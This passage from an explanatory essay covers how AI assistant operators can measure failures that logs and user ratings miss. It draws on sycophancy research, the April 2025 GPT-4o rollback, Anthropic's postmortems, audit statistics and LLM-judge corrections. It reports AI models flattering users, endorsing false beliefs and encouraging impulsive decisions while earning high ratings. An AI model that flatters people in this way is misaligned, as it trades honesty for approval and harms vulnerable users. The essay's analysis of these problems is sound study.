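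They then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average. The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that harm had already happened:

| What the conversation showed | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| Risk of harm, of any of the three kinds | Above average |
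| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had acted on the AI's words or judgement against their own values | Well below average |

The difference makes sense if ratings depend on whether the user has noticed the harm. People who sent messages that Claude had drafted sometimes came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they regretted it instantly. Most people who had adopted a conspiracy theory still believed it, so they saw no reason to complain.

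Sharma and colleagues could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. A person who regretted a message a week later and said nothing to Claude would appear in the data as a satisfied user. The people who leave ratings also differ from users in general, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. The study shows that a high approval rate can coexist with the harms it looked for, but because of these limits it doesn't prove that users prefer harmful answers.

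### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned this after updating GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning its responses were geared toward pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally looked good in offline evaluations. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and the company compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with employees and reports that testers preferred the update's answers and were more likely to return each day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt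 the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the evaluation and A/B test results.

Complaints began at once. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

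A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI had begun training the model partly to improve its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The A/B test also relied on such ratings, so it partly measured how well that training had worked. Testers liked the answers, and more testers would have given a more precise estimate of how much. The objections may have come from a minority too small to change the average, or from people who noticed the flattery only after seeing it many times.

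Some of the harm took months to emerge. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases weren't all due to the April update, which was in use for only a few days. The chief executive said the version that replaced it was also too sycophantic. During that period, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

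After August, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. The chatbot didn't necessarily cause their symptoms, since some people in any large population have them. But 0.07% of users is too small a group to noticeably affect an average satisfaction score, however badly the product serves them. Return visits could even make badly served users look well served. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

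### Cases with no recorded outcome

Some outcomes never reach the logs because the system prevented them. Suppose a bank's fraud filter blocks 300 of 10,000 payments. Of the 9,700 that go through, 10 turn out to be fraudulent, so the bank records an error rate of 0.1%. If 200 of the blocked payments were legitimate, the filter made 210 mistakes, or 2.1% of all payments. Some of the customers who were wrongly blocked complain to the bank, but others just use a different card.

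The same gap arises wherever a system decides who gets a loan, which patient sees a specialist or which video appears on screen. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reviews research on video recommendation, including attempts to estimate how viewers would have responded to videos they rarely or never saw. Such estimates need assumptions about the missing cases, and those assumptions can't be tested from the logs. A system's decisions can also change outcomes, as when a high interest rate makes a borrower default.

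### Anthropic's two postmortems

Averages and privacy rules both made a series of faults at Anthropic in 2025 harder to detect. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes three bugs in the software that runs Claude. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a compiler fault, sometimes excluded the most probable next word from the model's choices.

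The routing bug began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose, for illustration, that a normal request fails 5% of the time and a misrouted one 25%. The average failure rate would then rise only to 5.16%, which is easy to miss. But the routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to have the next ones sent there too. That user would see a failure rate closer to 25%, while most users would see no change. A routine adjustment on 29 August made the problem worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

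Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its own evaluations didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't freely examine the failures they needed to reproduce.

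Such rules protect people who confide in a chatbot, but they make measurement harder because the conversations that staff can read most easily are the ones somebody chose to report. Deletion rules have a similar effect. Sharma and colleagues could trace changes over a full year only in rated conversations, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a shorter time. Risky conversations became more common in that data, but the researchers couldn't tell whether use had changed or only the kind of person who leaves ratings.

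Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) described three more declines, this time caused by deliberate changes to the product, one of which contained a bug.

| Change | In effect | Days until the main fix |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | from 5 August 2025 | 30 |
| Stray characters in answers | from 25 August 2025 | 8 |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | from 4 March 2026 | 34 |
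| Claude Code keeps discarding its earlier reasoning | from 26 March 2026 | 15 |
| New instruction to keep answers short | from 16 April 2026 | 4 |

The company had known that less reasoning would slightly lower the quality of answers and had judged the extra speed worth it, but users disagreed. The other two changes were mistakes that the company's checks missed. One was meant to discard earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by the company's own staff all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions.

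The company tested the instruction to be brief internally for several weeks and saw no sign of harm. When it later investigated the complaints using a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

### What changes by the provider can show

In all these cases the provider had changed the system. Nothing suggests that unfamiliar users or questions caused the decline at OpenAI or Anthropic, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often distribution shift does harm. They are useful as tests of measurement, and in some ways they were easy ones. Each company had a dated list of its own changes, could run the old and new versions on the same prompts, and had many users willing to complain in public. The companies still took between four days and five weeks to reverse or repair the changes. When the users change instead, the provider has no release date to investigate or earlier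 version to restore.

The cases also show that complaints can work. Users noticed the problems before the evaluations did, even though most individual failures probably went unreported. If p is the share of requests that fail and v is the share of failures that lead to a complaint, then:

complaints per request = p × v

If v, the share of failures that users report, stays the same, complaints double when failures double, and an operator who hears about only one failure in ten can still see that something has gone wrong. Complaints can mislead when v and the failure rate p both change. For example, if p rises from 10% to 12% while v falls from 20% to 15%, complaints fall from 2% of requests to 1.8%, and the service appears to have improved.

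Flattery could lower v in this way, because a flattered user has less reason to object. A new group of users could also lower it. If a programming assistant becomes popular with beginners, it will receive requests unlike those it was tested on, from people less able to recognise a wrong answer. The failure rate would then rise while users objected to a smaller share of the failures, and the operator could detect this only with evidence that doesn't depend on users objecting.

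## How can the gap between logs and experience be measured?

Auditing a random sample of conversations provides evidence that doesn't depend on users objecting. Reviewers examine each conversation closely to find out whether the user got what they needed.

### A worked audit

Suppose an operator's automatic rules flag 2% of conversations as failures, and reviewers find that 90% of the flags are right. The reviewers then read 500 random conversations from the unflagged 98% and find 30 failures, a rate of 6%. The overall failure rate is:

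0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 6% = 1.8% + 5.9% = 7.7%

That is nearly four times the rate in the logs.

The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one random sample to another. For a share p̂ in a sample of m conversations, it is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/m), which is 1.06 percentage points here. Multiplying by 0.98 gives a standard error of 1.04 points for the overall rate. A 95% margin is about twice that, so the true rate is probably between 5.6% and 9.7%. The flagged conversations add little uncertainty, because an error of ten points in their 90% rate would change the total by only 0.2 points. Halving the margin would take about 2,000 unflagged conversations instead of 500.

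This calculation works only if the sample is random. Suppose long conversations make up a fifth of the unflagged ones and fail 10% of the time, while short ones fail 5% of the time. Reviewers who read only long conversations would put the overall rate at 11.6%. The chance of selection can vary between conversations, but the operator has to know it for each one, and it can't be zero for any. If long conversations are four times as likely as short ones to enter the sample, each should count a quarter as much.

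Reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss 20% of failures and wrongly mark 2% of good conversations as failures, a measured rate of 6% corresponds to a true rate of 5.1%. Nine or ten of the 30 conversations marked as failures would be false alarms, because good conversations are so much more common. Rereading those 30 would take little effort and remove many of the false alarms.

### Extending the audit with an AI judge

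A language model that grades conversations can read far more of them than people can, but its average verdict is biased. The risk monitor of Zhang and colleagues corrects such a bias with a few human labels. The general method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos and others introduced it in 2023. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write its estimate for a yes-or-no outcome as:

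θ̂ = (1/n) Σ Ŷᵢ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Ŷ is the judge's verdict and Y is the reviewer's, each coded as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers the n conversations that only the judge read, and the second estimates the judge's bias from the m conversations that both read.

The correction adds random error of its own, so a refined version gives the judge a weight λ:

θ̂ = reviewers' rate in the audit + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate in the audit)

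Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average if the operator sets λ using only earlier data. The table applies the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues to this audit of 500 conversations. It assumes that the judge alone reads another 20,000 conversations and that 6% of unflagged conversations are failures.

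| Failures the judge catches | Good conversations it fails | Judge's raw rate | 95% margin if λ = 1 | 95% margin with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | | | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 50% | 10% | 12.4% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 70% | 3% | 7.0% | 1.9 points | 1.6 points |
| 90% | 1% | 6.3% | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |

The judge in the third row saves the reviewers about 300 readings, and the one in the last row saves nearly 1,400. With λ = 1, the weakest judge makes the estimate less precise than using no judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites tests in which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to around 80%, so operators shouldn't assume theirs performs as well as the one in the last row.

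An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, estimates the judge's two error rates and solves for the true rate:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p̂ is the judge's raw rate, q₁ is the share of failures it catches, and q₀ is the share of good conversations it passes. Chen and colleagues prove that this estimate varies more than the prediction-powered one, but it is still tempting because an operator could measure q₀ and q₁ once and reuse them for every later model.

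Reusing a judge's old error rates on a new model can give the wrong answer. Suppose a judge catches 80% of the old model's failures and wrongly flags 3% of its good conversations. The old model fails in 6% of conversations and the new one in 8%, but the new model's failures are subtler and the judge catches only half of them. If the operator corrects with the old error rates, the estimated failure rate falls from 6% to 4.9%, so the service seems to have improved when it has got worse. Fiedler found a reversal of this kind when comparing two models on biology questions. The correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. For one of Fiedler's judges, it was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's.

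### When the correction fails

Prediction-powered inference moves the judge's average towards the reviewers' verdicts, which may be wrong. Suppose another 4% of unflagged conversations contain a plausible mistake about drug doses that neither the judge nor the reviewers know enough to notice. The true rate is then 10%, but the estimate stays near 6%, and a larger sample only narrows its margin of error. An operator can look for such blind spots by having specialists review technical subjects, or by mixing conversations with known mistakes into the reviewers' queue. The second check covers only the kinds of mistake that someone has already recognised.

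Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. For example, a traveller who needs a step-free shower may ask a chatbot for a hotel near the station without mentioning the shower. If the chatbot recommends a good hotel nearby, the judge and the reviewer may both approve the answer even though the traveller can't use the bathroom.

A judge's verdicts also depend on its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested judges whose prompts included a few graded examples. When most of the examples were acceptances, the measured accuracy on one set of questions rose by 26.8 points, although the answers were the same. Examples that were mostly rejections didn't have the opposite effect. An operator who edits the prompt should therefore measure the judge's errors again.

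The audit must also be large enough to contain failures. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 human labels before it reports a corrected result. Fifteen is far too few when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 6%, 15 random conversations have a 40% chance of containing no failures.

Agreement figures can make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. A classifier that rated every moderate case as severe could pass that test. Their initial screening also removed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem, so the main classifier never rated them.

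### Surveys, follow-up and outside records

Operators can ask users whether they got what they wanted, but many won't answer. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about their AI tools, about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Many of the 349 respondents in the final sample came through its staff's own networks, and METR warns that its results plausibly suffer from significant selection bias.

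Suppose an operator asks 1,000 random users whether the assistant solved their problem, and 20 of the 200 who reply say no. That is 10% of replies, but the true failure rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2%, if the assistant solved every nonrespondent's problem, to 82%, if it solved none of them. The operator can narrow this range by following up with a few nonrespondents, but not by sending more invitations if the response rate stays the same. If staff telephone a random 80 of the 800 who didn't reply, reach all of them, and find 16 unsolved problems, the estimated failure rate becomes 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%.

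The timing of the question also matters, because some harm appears only after the user acts. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and others in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. According to the study's title, the advice did not improve their well-being, which a rating at the end of the conversation could not have shown.

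Outside records can show what happened after a chat without relying on anyone's memory or willingness to reply. A bank can check whether a refund that its chatbot promised actually arrived. A shop can count the customers who call about the same problem within a week of a "resolved" chat. But these records cover only what an organisation writes down, so they miss customers who give up or go to a competitor. They also include problems that the assistant didn't cause. If 8% of customers call within a week of a chat, but 5% of similar customers call in any given week, only the extra three percentage points are evidence of a problem with the chat, and it is hard to establish which customers are similar.

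### Experiments that withhold the system

The operator randomly gives the system to some users and withholds it from others, which makes the two groups similar. It then compares them on an outcome that matters to users, such as whether their problem was solved within a week. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes a permanent version of this comparison at Facebook. Its testing platform keeps a holdout group of users who see none of the changes under test, so the company can measure the long-term effect of many changes together.

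Such experiments measure an average effect and don't identify individual failures. If an assistant saves nine out of ten users 10 minutes each but delays the tenth by an hour, users save three minutes on average, even though a tenth of them would have been better off without it.

The comparison also needs to include people who leave. Suppose a service succeeds 95% of the time for 8,000 users and 60% of the time for another 2,000, for an average of 88%. If half of the second group leave, the average among the remaining users rises to 91%, although nobody's service has improved. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) warns that, for this reason, averages over active users can miss the cumulative effect of a change.

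### Slow harm and Google's advertising experiments

Some harm builds up too slowly for an ordinary A/B test to detect, since these tests often last two weeks or less. Google's search advertising team faced this problem because people who see poor adverts gradually stop looking at adverts, a habit called ads blindness. Showing more adverts can therefore raise clicks at first but make people less willing to click later.

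A longer A/B test doesn't isolate the habit, because seasonal changes and software updates can have larger effects than the habit itself. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe a simple solution:

1. Show one random group of users the new selection of adverts and another group the old selection, usually for about three months.
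2. Then show both groups the same selection.
3. Compare how often they click. Any difference must come from what the groups saw earlier.

The result was available only at the end, so the team added a way to track the change as it happened. Each day, they randomly picked a new group of users who nearly always saw the old adverts and showed them the new ones for that day only. This group and the long-exposed group saw the same adverts that day, so comparing them showed how far the habit had developed.

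Across ten changes to the advertising system, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. If the time constant were 60 days, for example, a two-week test would capture only 21% of the eventual effect and a three-month test 78%. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes the change in willingness to click mainly to the quality of the adverts. Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the team reports that both users and the business benefited.

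Short tests usually show the correct direction of an effect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, who largely agreed that effects rarely reverse direction over time. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

The known cases where a short-term effect later reversed often involve the quality of content, which also matters most in an AI assistant's answers. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and other low-quality material for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives a similar example from web search, where worse results make people search more at first and then drive them away. Sigerson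 and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

The same design could test an assistant. An operator could give two groups different versions for three months, then give both the same version and compare how often each group checks its answers or acts on bad advice. The choice of outcome would matter as much as the test's length. Clicks were a suitable measure for Google because annoyed users stopped clicking, but return visits would be a poor measure for an assistant that makes people dependent on it.

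### Are users' own reports the standard?

Users know things about their experience that no log contains, but a trial by METR gives a strong reason to doubt that their reports are the truth other methods should try to estimate. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each one.

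Using AI increased the programmers' task time by 19%. They had expected it to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. At those rates, a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but felt like 48.

Those tools are long out of date, so METR tried to repeat the trial from August 2025 with newer ones and 57 developers, including 10 from the original group. METR (2026) reports these estimates:

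| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, and METR thinks the true gain was likely larger. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from taking part. Experiments that withhold a system become harder to run as the system becomes more useful, or as people come to believe it is.

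Ratings of advice are open to a similar doubt. Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval for risky conversations, and experiments help explain why. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

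*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of advice with a decision about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI's advice far higher than the human advice, by 0.89 standard deviations for quality. But donations did not differ significantly between the groups, averaging £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice.

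The donations show no sign that the AI's advice had more effect, though an operator who saw only the ratings would conclude that the AI was much the better adviser. A moderate effect is still possible, since the interval for AI advice compared with no advice runs from roughly £10 less to £1 more. There is also no correct amount to donate, so Maier and colleagues can't say whose advice was better.

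High ratings for flattering advice don't prove that the advice is harmful. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that the ordinary model was measurably sycophantic, but that talking to it still improved people's average accuracy on questions with a right answer.

The best argument for relying on reports is that a service exists to meet its users' goals, and users know those goals better than any reviewer does. A programmer may prefer 71 easy minutes with AI to 60 tiring ones without it, in which case the extra time isn't a failure. Reports also reveal problems that nobody planned to measure. For example, METR learned by asking developers that they were holding back tasks.

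The argument for measuring outcomes is that people can report only what they have observed. Someone who has accepted a false claim doesn't know that it is false, and nobody can observe how long the same task would have taken without AI. In the 2025 trial, the 19% figure came from the programmers' own records of how long each task took. But they misjudged how long the tasks would have taken without AI, which only the randomized comparison could estimate.

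The right standard depends on the claim. Users are the best source on whether they felt respected, but a bank record is better evidence that a refund arrived. For most services it makes sense to use both. An operator could ask a random sample of users at the start what they are trying to achieve, then check later whether they achieved it, using outside records where possible. Reviewers would then know the user's goal, which they usually don't. The most valuable cases to investigate would be those where the user is satisfied but the record shows a failure.

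### From the corrected rate to a cost

If the assistant in the audit handles 100,000 conversations a day, a failure rate of 7.7% means about 7,700 failures, with a 95% range of 5,600 to 9,700. At the earlier average loss of $12.70, these failures cost about $98,000 a day. Counting only the 2,000 flagged conversations would give an estimate of about $25,000.

That range accounts only for sampling error. Allowing for the possibility that reviewers missed a third of the failures among unflagged conversations raises the upper end to about 13,700 a day. An operator should show this allowance separately, because it comes from a judgement about the reviewers and won't shrink as the sample grows.

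Unflagged failures may also cost more or less than flagged ones, so reviewers should record the loss in each case as well as the verdict. Conversations where expensive failures occur then need a separate sample. Suppose one unflagged conversation in 500 ends in a $1,000 payment error, and these errors occur only in the 2% of conversations that involve payments. The errors cost $196,000 a day. A simple random sample of 500 would estimate that total with a margin of error of about $384,000, so the estimate would be almost useless. If the operator takes 250 of the 500 from conversations about payments, the margin falls to about $73,000, but the margin on the overall failure rate grows from two percentage points to nearly three.

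### Expense and privacy

A careful audit takes much more work than a quick read. Potts and Sudhof reviewed transcripts by hand and found that a single one could require extensive research, often with help from an AI. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand to understand how programmers spent their time, and these recordings covered only 29% of the hours worked.

If a thorough review takes half an hour and reviewers cost $60 an hour, reviewing 500 conversations costs $15,000. Halving the margin of error costs another $45,000. The sample size needed for a given margin hardly depends on how many users the service has. For the assistant with 100,000 conversations a day, the 500-conversation audit costs less than its failures do in four hours. For one with 1,000 a day, the audit costs as much as 15 days of failures, so small operators have more reason to rely on an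 AI judge or accept a wider margin.

A random audit also requires reading conversations that people didn't choose to share. If the operator reads only the conversations of users who consent, the sample is no longer random, because people who discuss illness or debt may be less willing to agree. Sharma and colleagues had language models summarise groups of conversations, so that researchers didn't view users' data without permission. But to find out what happened to a person after they received advice, researchers would have to link that person's conversations over time to their medical, financial or other records, which many users would have good reason to refuse.
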